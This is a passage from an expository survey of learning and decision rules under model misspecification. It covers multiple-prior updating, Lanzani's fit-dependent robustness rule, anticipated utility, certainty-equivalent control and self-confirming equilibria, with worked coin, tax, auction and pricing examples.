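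Updating each prior separately can also make an agent abandon its plans. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A maxmin agent bets on "black or yellow" (worth 2/3) instead of "red or yellow" (worth 1/3). Suppose it then learns whether the drawn ball is yellow before the bet pays out. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of red is between 1/3 (if the urn has no yellow balls) and 1 (if it has no black ones), so in the worst case a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0. The agent would then pay to switch to "red or yellow", and it knew from the beginning that neither answer could make it prefer the bet it chose.

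In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) rule this out with an axiom of dynamic consistency. If two plans give the same results up to now, and the agent will consider the first at least as good as the second whatever it learns next, it must consider the first at least as good today. They prove that a maxmin agent satisfies the axiom if and only if it updates each prior by Bayes' rule and its set of priors is rectangular. A rectangular set contains every combination of a belief about the next piece of news with beliefs about what would follow each possible piece of news, even when these beliefs come from different priors.

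In the urn, the probability of yellow ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red if the ball is not yellow ranges from 1/3 to 1. A rectangular set must include every combination of the two, so it includes urns with as few as 10 red balls and as many as 90. The bet on "black or yellow" is now worth 0 at worst, while "red or yellow" is still worth 1/3. The agent now plans consistently, but it prefers "red or yellow", which reverses its original choice, and it acts as if it did not know that the urn holds 30 red balls.

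Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency may be limiting, but they argue that without it, one can predict behaviour only by also assuming how an agent resolves the conflict between its present and future preferences.

Rectangular sets can also prevent learning. If an agent considers any chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.9 possible on every toss, its rectangular set includes coins whose chance changes from toss to toss in any pattern within that range, so the agent learns nothing about the next toss from past ones. The theorem also allows a range that narrows as data arrive, but it gives no rule for narrowing it.

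### Updating with a fixed allowance for error

In 2007 Hansen and Sargent proposed a scheme with a separate adversary for each kind of doubt. One adversary distorts the predictions of each model q at a price λ, which gives the action a robust value V(q) under that model. The other distorts the agent's weights at a price ξ, so that the action is worth

−ξ log Σ μ(q) exp(−V(q)/ξ).

The weights μ(q) follow Bayes' rule. Hansen and Miao likewise separate the problem of a misspecified predictive distribution from that of a misspecified prior.

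Data reduce doubt about the weights but not about the predictions. Suppose an agent trusts each model's predictions, sets ξ to 1, and starts with equal weights. After ten typical tosses, the weight on the 0.9 model is 9 per cent. The second adversary raises it to 21 per cent, which cuts the value of a bet on tails from 0.11 to 0.05. After a hundred tosses, the weight is too small for the distortion to matter. If the agent also doubts the predictions, with λ = 2, it will decline the bet on tails forever, even if the 0.4 model is exactly right. According to Lanzani, the 2007 paper lets the penalty vary over time to keep the agent's plans consistent, not in response to how well the models fit.

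Also in 2007, Epstein and Schneider published a rule that lets an agent discard beliefs and readopt them later, which Lanzani restates. At each date, the agent keeps only the combinations of a prior and a sequence of likelihoods that make the whole history at least β times as probable as the combination that makes it most probable. The agent then updates the remaining priors and applies maxmin to the resulting beliefs.

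Suppose an agent has two priors, one certain that the probability of heads is 0.4 and the other certain that it is 0.9, and that β is 0.2. After five heads, the history is only 0.017 times as probable under 0.4 as under 0.9. This ratio is below β, so the agent drops 0.4 and bets on heads. If two tails follow, the ratio rises to 0.62, and the agent takes 0.4 back and stops betting. After two more tails, it drops 0.9 and bets on tails. A surprise can therefore widen the set of priors the agent uses, which cannot happen if an agent permanently deletes the models it rejects.

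This agent will still end up betting on tails if the true chance is 0.6. The rule also allows a range of likelihoods around each value. If the agent treats 0.4 as anything from 0.25 to 0.55, it will not bet, but then it will also not bet if 0.4 is exactly right. Lanzani observes that no version of the rule both protects an agent whose models are wrong and lets it do as well as possible when they are right.

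Statisticians have also proposed tempered posteriors, which discount the data by raising each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

new weight ∝ prior weight × (likelihood)^η.

Grünwald has advocated them for misspecified models. In the coin example, an η between 0.1 and 0.2 would bring the overconfident learner's weights close to those of the agent that considers every possible chance of heads. According to Lanzani, the economist Tomasz Strzalecki has shown that fear that the likelihoods are misspecified can cause a similar underreaction to data.

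Tempering slows the naive learner but doesn't change its eventual conclusion. With typical tosses and equal initial weights, the learner switches to tails after about six tosses. An η of 0.15 delays the switch until about the fortieth toss.

More radically, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker allow an agent to replace the log-likelihood with a loss that matters for the decision. In the coin game, the agent could score each model by the payoff of the best bet under that model. The best bet under the 0.9 model is heads, which gains 0.2 a round on average, while the best bet under the 0.4 model is tails, which loses 0.2. The weight would then move to the 0.9 model, and the agent would profit even though this model fits worse. This works because the agent sees every toss and can calculate what each bet would have earned. If it saw only the results of its own actions, it could not compare the models this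 way.

### Doubt that depends on fit

Lanzani keeps Bayes' rule for the weights and uses a separate formula for the concern. The agent ranks actions by the average of their robust values, as described earlier, and after t observations it sets

κ_t = LLR_t / (c × t), where LLR_t = log [ max over p of p(data) / max over q in Q of q(data) ].

LLR stands for log-likelihood ratio. The numerator inside the logarithm is the probability of the data under the best unstructured model, and the denominator is their probability under the best structured model. The positive constant c determines how strongly a poor fit raises the agent's concern.

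The log-likelihood ratio compares Q with models outside it, so it retains the evidence of poor overall fit that the naive learner loses. For a coin, the best unstructured model is the observed frequency of heads, and dividing the log-likelihood ratio by t gives the relative entropy between that frequency and the best model in Q. If 60 per cent of the tosses are heads, this is 0.081, and with c = 0.1 the concern is 0.81. The agent accepts a bet on tails only if κ is below 0.405, so it refuses. If the coin has a 0.4 chance of heads, the log-likelihood ratio averages about one half after a hundred tosses. The concern is then about 0.05 and continues to fall towards zero, so the agent bets on tails and earns 0.2 a round.

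Dividing by t is important because the log-likelihood ratio grows without limit if the models are even slightly wrong. The total is enough for rejecting false models, but an agent needs the average to judge how wrong its models are. Lanzani expresses this idea in an axiom called Asymptotic Frequentism, which requires the agent to have similar preferences after any two sufficiently long histories with similar frequencies of outcomes. An agent that sees 60 per cent heads should therefore be about as concerned that its models are wrong after ten thousand tosses as after a million.

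The same κ applies to every model in the set. Lanzani considers a separate κ for each model but objects that this would count the same evidence twice, because Bayes' rule already lowers the weight of a model that fits worse than the others. He interprets κ as doubt about an assumption that all the models share, such as that a tax schedule is linear, rather than doubt about a particular estimate of the tax rate.

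He distinguishes three types of agent by comparing κ with the average log-likelihood ratio, LLR/t, as data accumulate:

- lenient: κ becomes negligible relative to the average, for example κ = LLR/t²
- demanding: κ grows without limit relative to the average, for example κ = LLR/√t
- statistically sophisticated: κ stays proportional to the average, as in the formula above

A lenient agent blames chance for failures too persistent to be chance. If the coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, the agent's concern fades to zero and it bets on tails like the naive learner. A demanding agent treats small discrepancies as serious failures. Lanzani connects this type with the "law of small numbers", the mistaken expectation that even short samples will closely match the true probabilities. Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.91 and the best model puts it at 0.9. Betting on heads earns an average of 0.82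 a round, but a demanding agent with κ = LLR/√t will stop doing so after about fifteen million tosses. A sophisticated agent with c = 0.1 has a long-run concern of only 0.006 and keeps betting on heads.

### The safety and consistency result

Lanzani's argument for the sophisticated type rests on two properties, each with a tolerance ε:

- ε-safety: whatever the true process, the agent's long-run average payoff is at most ε below the best payoff it could guarantee against every possible outcome
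- ε-consistency under correct specification: if some model in Q is close enough to the truth for every action, the agent's long-run average payoff is at most ε below the expected payoff of the truly best action

In the coin game, staying out guarantees a payoff of 0. The naive learner is not safe because it can lose 0.2 per round. An agent with a fixed κ above 0.405 avoids that loss, but it is not consistent because it also refuses to bet on tails when the 0.4 model is right.

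Proposition 1 of Lanzani's paper shows that for any ε above zero and any decision problem that meets certain conditions, there is a constant c that makes the sophisticated rule both ε-safe and ε-consistent. It also shows that in at least one such problem, the coin game with ε = 0.05, no lenient or demanding rule has both properties.

The proof of safety concerns an agent that often takes an action whose true average payoff is noticeably below the guarantee. If the results fit the best model well, the agent expects the low payoff and avoids the action at any κ. If they fit badly, the average log-likelihood ratio stays above some positive level, and a small enough c then makes κ so high that the agent rejects any action that could yield noticeably less than the guarantee. When a model is nearly right, the average log-likelihood ratio falls close to zero. κ therefore does too, and the agent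 acts almost like an ordinary Bayesian with good models.

The choice of c still matters a great deal. For models 0.4 and 0.9, the formula gives the following long-run behaviour. The agent stays out if the true chance of heads is outside both ranges.

| Constant c | Chances of heads at which it bets on tails | Chances of heads at which it bets on heads | Largest average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
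| 0.2 | 0.21 to 0.60 | above 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 to 0.54 | above 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 to 0.50 | above 0.73 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.83 to 0.96 | 0 |

A lower c removes the losses but makes the agent turn down profitable bets more often, including some that do better than its models predict. If heads come up only 20 per cent of the time, a bet on tails earns 0.6 a round, three times what the 0.4 model predicts. With c = 0.1, however, the poor fit raises κ to 0.92 and the agent declines the bet. The log-likelihood ratio measures the size of the models' error but not whether the error helps or harms the agent. Proposition 1 permits the agent to decline such bets, because it requires good performance only when the models are nearly right and otherwise requires only that the agent not do noticeably worse than the guarantee.

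### What the result requires

The constant c depends on the payoffs, actions and models, but not on the true process, which the agent doesn't know. Because κ is a concern per unit of utility, c must be measured in units of utility, and no single value suits every problem. With c fixed, the data can still change κ, whereas an agent with a fixed λ has the same doubt however well or badly its models predict. Someone who found λ arbitrary may still find c arbitrary too.

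Safety is also a modest requirement. It is valuable in the coin game because the agent can stay out. If the agent had to bet, the most it could guarantee would be −1, so every rule would be safe. A central bank is closer to an agent that has to bet, since no interest rate protects it against every shock.

To calculate κ, the agent also has to consider distributions outside Q. If the number of outcomes is finite, it can compare Q with every possible distribution. If outcomes are continuous, it has to restrict the alternatives, because a distribution concentrated exactly on the past observations would always fit infinitely better than any continuous model. Lanzani shows that Proposition 1 still holds if the alternatives omit the true distribution, provided that they include one closer to it than the best model in Q.

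In the coin game, the best unstructured model puts the chance of heads at 0.6. The agent uses this figure to measure its doubt but not to choose its bet, which seems odd because betting on heads would earn an average of 0.2 a round. This rule makes more sense for a central bank, whose best unstructured model may be little more than a record of what happened under past policies. The bank can learn from this record that its structured models fit badly, but it still needs them to predict the effects of a policy it has never tried.

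Proposition 1 also requires that one model be the unique best fit whatever the agent does, and that any two models that make nearly the same predictions for one action do so for the others. The coin meets both conditions because the agent's bets do not affect it. Bandit problems, in which the agent learns about an option only by trying it, generally do not meet both.

Lanzani gives an example with two actions that leads to a self-confirming error. The safe action always yields 0. The risky action yields 0.9 if it wins and −1.1 if it loses. The chance of winning is 0.9 under one model and 0.1 under the other, and the agent gives the two models equal weight. The first model is correct, so the risky action would yield 0.7 a round on average. But the agent expects it to lose 0.1 on average, so it always chooses the safe action. Both models predict the results of the safe action perfectly, so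 κ stays at zero and the weights never change.

The agent makes this mistake because it is myopic, meaning that it maximises the current round's payoff and gives no value to what it might learn. It would make the same mistake if it never doubted its models, so the rule for κ is not the cause. Lanzani reports that with the sophisticated rule the loss in this kind of problem shrinks to zero as the agent becomes more patient. But a patient agent faces the earlier difficulty with planning, because κ changes with the data. An agent that trusts its models today may want to take a certain bet next year even if the models predict badly in the meantime, and then refuse the bet when the time comes because its concern has risen.

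## Acting on the latest estimate as if it were true

An agent that plans far ahead has to plan for its own changes of mind, which is difficult even if its concern about misspecification stays constant. Each possible observation leads to different beliefs and so to different actions, which produce different data. Many agents in economics and engineering avoid the problem by planning as if their current estimate were certain and permanent. When new data change the estimate, they make a new plan.

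The economist David Kreps developed this approach in *Anticipated Utility and Dynamic Choice* (1998). As Evans and McGough (2020), in *Agent-level Adaptive Learning*, describe it, an anticipated-utility agent repeats four steps:

1. Re-estimate the model from all the data so far.
2. Find the plan for the whole future that would be best if this estimate were exactly right and would never change.
3. Take the first action in the plan.
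4. Observe the result and return to step 1.

### Two omissions

The agent ignores that it will learn more and that its model may be wrong. An agent can correct either omission without correcting the other.

Suppose an agent in the coin game gives the 0.4 model a weight of 0.6 and the 0.9 model a weight of 0.4, so it puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.6. An anticipated-utility agent treats this figure as permanent and puts the chance of two heads in a row at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A naive Bayesian with the same weights takes the weighted average of the two models' predictions for the pair, 0.16 and 0.81, and gets 0.42. Its answer is higher because a first head would raise its estimate for the second toss to 0.7. The two agents agree about the next toss, but the anticipated-utility agent underestimates the chance of long runs of good or bad luck.

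A full Bayesian also chooses actions for what they will reveal. The agent described earlier sees a toss only when it bets on heads, and it stays out because it expects to lose 0.28 a round. An anticipated-utility agent with the same beliefs would stay out forever. But if the game lasts a thousand rounds, the agent could bet on the first 20 tosses and continue only if at least 11 landed heads. It would expect to lose 5.6 on those 20 bets but to gain about 19 over the whole game. A full Bayesian would find this strategy or a better one.

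Planning to learn does not protect an agent whose models are all wrong. In *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015), Esponda and Pouzo study agents who behave optimally given their models but, like the naive learner, never question them. By contrast, Hansen and Sargent's robust agent with a single reference model guards against errors in that model but does not expect to replace it as data arrive.

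### How close it comes to full Bayesian choice

Cogley and Sargent (2008), in *Anticipated Utility and Rational Expectations as Approximations of Bayesian Decision Making*, tested this shortcut, called anticipated utility, on consumers who want to smooth their spending. Their income switches between two states with probabilities they don't know. Cogley and Sargent computed the exact Bayesian rule and compared it with anticipated utility and with rational expectations, where consumers already know the probabilities. In the working-paper version, they report that anticipated utility approximated the Bayesian rule better than rational expectations did over a range of examples. Both anticipated utility and full Bayesian learning raised the reward that investors demand per unit of risk above its level under rational expectations.

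A consumer cannot affect her income in this problem, so she cannot learn about it by experimenting. A problem in which actions produce the evidence is a harder test. Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005), in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, consider a policymaker in the early 1960s who has two models of unemployment. In the first, which they name after Samuelson and Solow, higher inflation lowers unemployment even if everyone expects it. In the second, named after Lucas, only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, and the best policy is to aim for zero inflation. The two models fit American data from 1948 to 1963 almost equally well.

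Cogley and colleagues solve the policymaker's problem twice. In the first version, the policymaker knows that Bayes' rule will change the weights on the two models and takes this into account when setting inflation. In the second, the policymaker plans as if today's weights were permanent, but still updates them every quarter. The difference in value between the two policies turns out to be well under 1 per cent of the expected loss. Deliberate experiments shorten the time it takes to learn the truth by only about a tenth:

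| True model | Initial weight on the true model | Median quarters to learn it, with experiments | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson–Solow | 0.5 | 39 | 45 |
| Lucas | 0.5 | 87 | 93 |
| Samuelson–Solow | 0.01 | 247 | 267 |
| Lucas | 0.01 | 97 | 107 |

The shortcut does well here because the policymaker learns a good deal without deliberately experimenting. Random shocks move inflation whatever the policy, and a policymaker who believes in the Samuelson–Solow model also varies inflation in response to unemployment, which tests the model. A policymaker who is nearly sure of the Lucas model, however, keeps inflation close to zero and learns only from the shocks, so if that belief is wrong, correcting it takes more than sixty years.

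Because this policymaker plans with both models, the policy raises inflation when unemployment is high even if the Samuelson–Solow model has a weight of only 0.2. The Lucas model predicts that this would not affect unemployment, but the policymaker cares much less about inflation than about unemployment, so even a small chance of reducing unemployment justifies the policy. At that weight, a policymaker who planned with only the more likely model would aim for zero inflation and learn more slowly.

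Experimenting matters more in some cases than the average loss indicates. If the Lucas model is true, average inflation over the first ten years can be about 40 per cent higher without deliberate experiments. The gain from experimenting also rises significantly if the policymaker dislikes inflation as much as unemployment, because the ordinary policy then varies inflation less and the policymaker learns less from it.

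Some economists would reject the experiments even so. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote that one does not experiment on a real economy merely to improve one's estimates, and Lucas took a similar view. Cogley and colleagues suggest that both may have suspected that neither model on the list was correct. An experiment designed to separate two false models may be worth little, and a badly designed one can be worse than no experiment. Cogley and colleagues also admit that their policymaker has an easy task, with two fully specified models that make very different predictions. They say that if real policymakers' doubts are broader and vaguer, their analysis substantially understates how hard it is to decide and learn.

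### When future learning matters more

Anticipated utility approximates Bayesian behavior badly for some investors. A Bayesian can't predict which way her estimate of long-run growth will move, and each revision changes her forecast for the whole future. *Parameter Learning in General Equilibrium* (Collin-Dufresne, Johannes and Lochstoer, 2016) shows that this risk matters a great deal to investors who dislike bad news about the distant future even apart from its effect on their consumption today. An anticipated-utility investor ignores this risk because she expects never to revise her estimate.

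They derive a formula for the case in which consumption growth is independent from one period to the next, with an unknown mean and a known standard deviation σ. Let γ be the investor's risk aversion, β her discount factor, and A the variance of her belief about the mean, divided by σ². If her willingness to shift consumption over time is the same as under logarithmic utility, the reward she demands per unit of risk is

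γσ√(1+A) + (γ−1) × [β/(1−β)] × Aσ/√(1+A).

An anticipated-utility investor demands only γσ. With logarithmic utility, γ is 1, so the second term vanishes and the two answers are almost the same.

The doubting American consumer from the earlier calibration has logarithmic utility but behaves like an investor with a γ of about 34. If she had to estimate average growth from only the 235 quarters of data, A would be 1/235. With σ = 0.005 and β = 0.995, anticipated utility then gives a reward for risk of 0.17 a quarter, and the full formula gives 0.31. Anticipated utility is nearly accurate for a consumer who trusts her model, but here it gives only a little over half the full reward, because fear of misspecification makes her more sensitive to news about the distant future. This result concerns asset prices and does not show that using anticipated utility would lead her to make worse choices.

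Full Bayesian planning takes a lot of computation because the agent's beliefs become part of the problem's state. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics*, solve the planning problem for a household that has a finite list of possible transition probabilities for the economy. In their application, households that give some weight to less persistent regimes save more while they are learning, and much of the extra wealth remains after their beliefs have converged. The method requires a short list, however. If every coefficient of a large model were unknown, there would be too many state variables to compute a solution.

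Evans and McGough object that even anticipated utility is too demanding for people, since step 2 still requires them to solve a difficult planning problem. They also doubt that an agent should optimise fully over an indefinite future with a model it has estimated badly. In the method they prefer, the agent estimates directly from experience how much an extra unit of savings will be worth next period, and weighs this against the value of consuming it now. This limits how far the agent extrapolates a poor model, although its estimate of the value of savings can also be wrong.

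### Certainty-equivalent control

Engineers use the same shortcut under the name of certainty-equivalent control. Suppose a controller has to keep a quantity x, such as the deviation of a room's temperature from its target, close to zero. It chooses an input u, and

x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + noise.

The noise has a variance of 1, and the loss in each period is x² + u². If the controller knows a and b, the best rule is u = −g x, where the gain g is a constant that does not depend on the variance of the noise, so the controller can ignore the noise when it chooses g. A certainty-equivalent controller also ignores its uncertainty about a and b. It estimates them, puts the estimates into the formula for g, and repeats this as data arrive.

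Suppose that a and b are both 1. The best gain is then about 0.618, with an average cost of 1.618 a period. But suppose the controller has come to estimate a at 0.75 and b at 0.25. The best gain for these values is exactly 1/3. Under this rule the true system follows

x_{t+1} = (1 − 1/3) x_t + noise = ⅔ x_t + noise,

and the estimated model predicts

x_{t+1} = (0.75 − 0.25/3) x_t + noise = ⅔ x_t + noise.

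The two predictions are identical. The controller's cost is 2 per period, which is 24 per cent more than necessary but exactly what its model predicts. Any pair of values with a − b/3 = 2/3 would fit equally well. Because u is always the same multiple of x, the data show only the combined effect of the system and the rule, and can't distinguish a weak input acting on a stable system from a strong input acting on an unstable one. Engineers call this the closed-loop identification problem.

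This is a self-confirming error. Data from a period with a different gain would expose it, and so would a little random variation in u. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to u raises the loss by only 0.03 per period. After a thousand periods, the standard error of the estimate of b is about 0.32, so the true value of 1 lies more than two standard errors from 0.25. The experiment adds about 30 to the total loss, and the better rule then reduces the loss by up to 0.38 in every later period.

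Once the estimates are close, the remaining errors add little to the cost, because the cost is nearly flat around the best gain. A gain that is 0.1 too low raises the cost by 2.1 per cent, and one that is 0.05 too low raises it by only 0.5 per cent. Mania, Tu and Recht proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) that, in general, for linear systems with quadratic costs, the extra cost grows with the square of the estimation error, provided the error is small enough.

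The agent can therefore reduce its exploration over time. If the variance of the added noise falls in proportion to 1/√t, the exploration adds about 1/√t to the loss in period t. The squared estimation error shrinks at the same rate, so the total loss over T periods grows like √T and the average loss per period goes to zero. Simchowitz and Foster proved in 2020 that no method can improve on this rate in general, apart from logarithmic factors. For these systems, an agent loses little by ignoring its uncertainty, as long as it adds some random noise to its actions.

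The argument depends on the estimation error going to zero, which requires the true system to be linear with constant coefficients. If it isn't, more data lead the controller to the best-fitting linear model, and the remaining error adds to the loss in every period, so the total loss grows in proportion to T. Light exploration also tests only actions close to the current ones. A shop that varies its price by a few pence will learn precisely how demand responds near that price, but not whether halving the price would attract a different kind of customer. Its linear demand curve may give a precise but wrong prediction for the halved price.

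### Robots that replan

Many AI agents now plan with a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of each action. Assran and colleagues at Meta published one example, V-JEPA 2, in 2025. They trained its predictor on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms, then used it to control arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. The system searches for a sequence of movements that the model predicts will bring the camera's view close to a picture of the goal. It carries out the first movement, takes a new camera image and replans.

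The loop resembles anticipated utility without step 1, because the model does not change while the robot works. Replanning corrects only the estimate of where the arm is. Assran and colleagues report that the system is sensitive to the camera's position. The model must infer from the image which way each command will move the arm, and it sometimes gets the direction wrong.

Replanning can compensate for such an error only if the error is small enough. Suppose every movement goes 30 degrees to the left of the direction the model predicts, and the robot always tries to cover the whole remaining distance at once. The first movement leaves it 52 per cent of the original distance from the goal, and the third leaves it within 14 per cent. If the error is 60 degrees, each movement leaves the robot as far from the goal as before, however often it replans. A robot that re-estimated its model after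 each movement could correct the angle after one or two attempts.

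## Whether fear of misspecification corrects or entrenches errors

An agent can re-estimate its model after every observation and still repeat a mistake forever if its actions never produce evidence that the model is wrong. Fear of misspecification might help, because it can change what the agent does even when its beliefs stay the same. But it might also entrench the mistake by keeping the agent away from unfamiliar actions that would have revealed it.

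### Where a doubting agent settles

Lanzani proves where an agent can end up if its behaviour settles, meaning that from some date on it repeats a single action. Suppose that no structured model matches the outcomes of that action. The result then depends on how the agent turns poor fit into concern:

- A lenient agent, which blames too much on chance, ends up in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, just like a naive learner.
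- A demanding agent, which treats small discrepancies as serious failures, ends up in a maxmin equilibrium. It takes the action with the best worst case, counting every outcome to which its models give a positive probability.
- A statistically sophisticated agent, whose concern κ is the average log-likelihood ratio divided by a constant c, ends up with the robust best reply to the models that fit best.

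For the sophisticated agent, κ settles at the relative entropy between the true outcomes of the repeated action and the best-fitting model, divided by c. The action therefore produces the data that determine both the best-fitting model and the agent's concern, and it must be the best action given both. Two identical agents can end up with different degrees of caution if early luck leads one to an action that their models explain well and the other to one that they explain badly.

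If a structured model perfectly matches the outcomes of the repeated action, the sophisticated agent's concern about misspecification fades to zero and it settles into a self-confirming equilibrium. Its doubt therefore cannot correct an error that cannot be detected in the data. Under this rule, the overconfident worker described earlier would never begin to doubt her model, because her output ends up exactly as she expects.

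### Better actions, unchanged beliefs

In the coin game, the error does show up in the data. As described earlier, a sophisticated agent that sees every toss stops betting on tails and stays out if c is below 0.2. A demanding agent also stays out, because either bet could lose 1.

Doubt leads the agent to stay out, so it earns 0 a round instead of losing 0.2. This recovers only half of what the false belief was costing it, because its weight on the 0.4 model still approaches one and it never makes the bet on heads that would earn 0.2.

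Lanzani finds a similar improvement in problems where the returns from an action diminish but the agent thinks they are constant. One case is the taxpayer described earlier, who works too much because she believes that tax is proportional to income. In her model the tax rate is random, so a higher income exposes her to more risk, and if she doubts her model she reduces that exposure by earning less. Similarly, a firm that ignores the effect of its output on the price produces too much, and it produces less if it doubts its model.

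Suppose the taxpayer can earn 1 or 2. The average tax rate is 25 per cent on the lower income and 50 per cent on the higher, and earning the higher income takes extra effort worth 0.4. The lower income is better for her, since it leaves her 0.75 after tax and effort instead of 0.6. But while she earns 2, she observes a rate of 50 per cent, applies it to an income of 1, concludes that this would leave her only 0.5, and keeps earning 2. The rate also varies randomly with a variance of 1, whereas she assumes a variance of 2.

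This wrong variance gives a relative entropy of about 0.097, so κ is 0.097/c. At her estimated rate, the robust value of the higher income is 0.6 − 4κ and that of the lower income is 0.5 − κ. She gives up the higher income once κ exceeds 1/30, which requires c to be below about 2.9. (Lanzani's own illustration uses the same figures with c = 10, but this gives a κ of only about 0.01, too little to change her choice.)

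She may give up the higher income without settling on the lower one. While she earns 1, she observes a rate of 25 per cent and expects the higher income to leave her 1.1. She keeps earning 1 only if κ exceeds about 0.117, which requires c to be below about 0.83. If c is between that value and the one below which she gives up the higher income, she settles on neither.

In this example, the correction also depends heavily on luck. As long as she repeats one income, her proportional model predicts her average tax exactly and misfits only because it has the variance wrong. If it had the variance right, κ would be zero and she would overwork forever. Her concern at a settled income does not depend on how progressive the schedule is, even though her model wrongly treats the tax as proportional.

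Doubt can also overcorrect her mistake. Suppose she can choose any income and the average rate rises in a straight line through the same two points. Her mistake is to ignore that earning more raises her rate. If κ is 1/8, doubt happens to offset this mistake exactly. With a higher κ, or c below about 0.77, she works too little. Lanzani proves that the doubting agent does no more than the naive one, but this doesn't guarantee that the doubting agent comes closer to the optimum.

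There is some evidence that people do not fully act on their wrong models. Lanzani reports that Rees-Jones and Taubinsky (2020) found that about 40 per cent of people held beliefs that fit the proportional-tax mistake, but that 20 per cent fewer acted on it. Doubt would explain the gap, but so would anything else that weakens the link between what people believe about taxes and how much they work. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022) ran a more direct test, an experiment with people who neglected base rates. After 200 rounds, their average choices lay between the best choice under their wrong model and the best choice if all outcomes were equally likely. They seem to have relied less on the model without replacing it with the frequencies they had seen. A second group that began without a definite model came much closer to the best choice. This resembles the coin game, in which the action improves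 more than the belief does.

### When doubt makes an error worse

An agent that doubts its model shifts towards actions whose payoffs vary less under that model. This helps the taxpayer and the agent that bets on tails, because both were taking too much risk, but it hurts an agent whose error already makes it too cautious.

Lanzani's example is a buyer who bids for goods of unknown quality and pays her own bid if it is at least what the seller asks. Sellers of better goods ask for more, but the buyer believes that price and quality are unrelated, a mistake known as correlation neglect. She tends to bid too little because she doesn't realise that a higher bid would also bring her better goods. Prices and qualities visibly move together, so her model fits badly and her concern that it is misspecified rises. Since bidding zero gives a certain payoff, this concern makes taking part in the market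 less attractive.

Suppose half the goods are worth 2 to a buyer and their sellers ask for 1, while the other half are worth 10 and their sellers ask for 3. After every round, the buyer sees the good's value and the seller's asking price, even if she buys nothing. A bid of 3 buys every good and earns 3 on average. A bid of 1 buys only the goods worth 2 and earns 0.5 on average. She wrongly thinks a bid of 1 would buy goods of average quality, so she values it at 2.5. If she trusts her model, she still bids 3, which is the right choice.

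The relative entropy between the true distribution of price and quality and her best-fitting model is log 2, or about 0.69. A bid of 3 could lose 1 on a poor good, but a bid of 1 can't lose anything, so doubt favours the lower bid. She switches to it once κ exceeds about 0.23, which happens for any c below about 3, and then earns 0.5 a round instead of 3. She has plenty of data and is right to doubt her model, but the doubt moves her from the right bid to the wrong one.

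### Familiar and unfamiliar actions

In these examples, the agent doubts its model's predictions for every action. But an agent that has repeated an action for years may know its results well and be unsure only about the alternatives. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) study this case in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*. Their agents are averse to ambiguity but do not doubt that one of the models they consider is correct. The main theorem is that greater ambiguity aversion can only enlarge the set of self-confirming equilibria.

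If an agent repeats an action in equilibrium, that action remains its best choice when the agent becomes more averse to ambiguity but keeps the same beliefs. The agent has learned the long-run distribution of the action's payoffs, so the action's value no longer depends on the agent's attitude to ambiguity. Greater aversion therefore leaves that value unchanged, while every untried action is worth the same or less.

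The leading example is a player with three options. She can take a sure payment between 1 and 1.5, or play one of two guessing games against opponents drawn from a large population. In the low-stakes game, she calls heads or tails and gets 2 if her opponent has chosen the same side and 1 otherwise. In the high-stakes game, she gets 4 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose half the opponents choose heads and half choose tails. The low-stakes game then pays 1.5 on average, and the high-stakes game pays 2.

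A player who has always chosen the low-stakes game knows that it is worth 1.5. If she is neutral to ambiguity, she switches, because whatever probability she gives to heads, at least one of the two calls in the other game is worth 2 or more. But suppose she thinks it equally likely that all opponents in the high-stakes game choose heads and that all of them choose tails. If she is averse to ambiguity and evaluates expected payoffs by their square roots, either call is worth (½√4 + ½√0)² = 1. She stays with the low-stakes game and never discovers that the other would pay more. An extremely averse player may even take the sure payment for ever, since that teaches her nothing about either game. (These players must choose a definite call. A player who could toss a fair coin to decide between heads and tails would be sure of an average of 2 from the high-stakes game.)

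The theorem requires players to observe their own payoffs. Otherwise, even a habitual action remains ambiguous, and greater ambiguity aversion may lead the agent to abandon it. If the agent observes its payoffs and receives the same information whatever it does, its attitude to ambiguity stops mattering. It then learns the long-run value of every action, including those it has never taken, and every self-confirming equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player makes a best reply to what the others actually do.

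### Certainty traps

A larger set of possible stable outcomes does not mean that agents will reach the bad ones. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, therefore study a single agent that learns over time, cares about the future and may experiment. They find that ambiguity aversion tends to make the agent stop experimenting early and keep repeating an action with known odds, from which it can learn nothing new. They call this a certainty trap.

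They illustrate this with a monopolist who can charge a low or a high price. She knows that nine customers in ten will pay the low price. She thinks it equally likely that eight in ten or none will pay the high price. Suppose she earns 5 on each sale at the low price and 12 at the high price, and eight in ten would in fact pay the high price. The low price then brings in 4.5 per customer and the high price 9.6.

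If she is neutral to ambiguity and considers only the next customer, she values the high price at 4.8 and tries it. The first customer buys with 80 per cent probability, which proves that the high price works. If the customer doesn't buy, her weight on the good model falls to one sixth, she values the high price at only 1.6, and she returns to the low price permanently. Even the neutral monopolist therefore has a 20 per cent chance of getting stuck at the low price. An ambiguity-averse monopolist who uses the square-root rule values the high price at 2.4 and never tries it, so she is certain to get stuck.

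The general results compare a neutral agent with an averse one that has the same beliefs. If the neutral agent chooses an action whose odds all its models agree on, so does the averse agent. The averse agent also settles at least as quickly, and whenever it ends up with the truly best action, so does the neutral agent. These last two results depend on several conditions:

- Only one action has odds that the agent's models disagree about, such as the high price.
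- At some point, at least one model that the agent still considers possible predicts everything it will go on to observe as accurately as the truth does.
- The agent updates by Bayes' rule and cannot commit itself to a plan, so it chooses each action knowing how it will want to behave later.

When only one action is ambiguous, the degree of ambiguity aversion affects how likely the agent is to reach each resting point, but not which resting points are possible.

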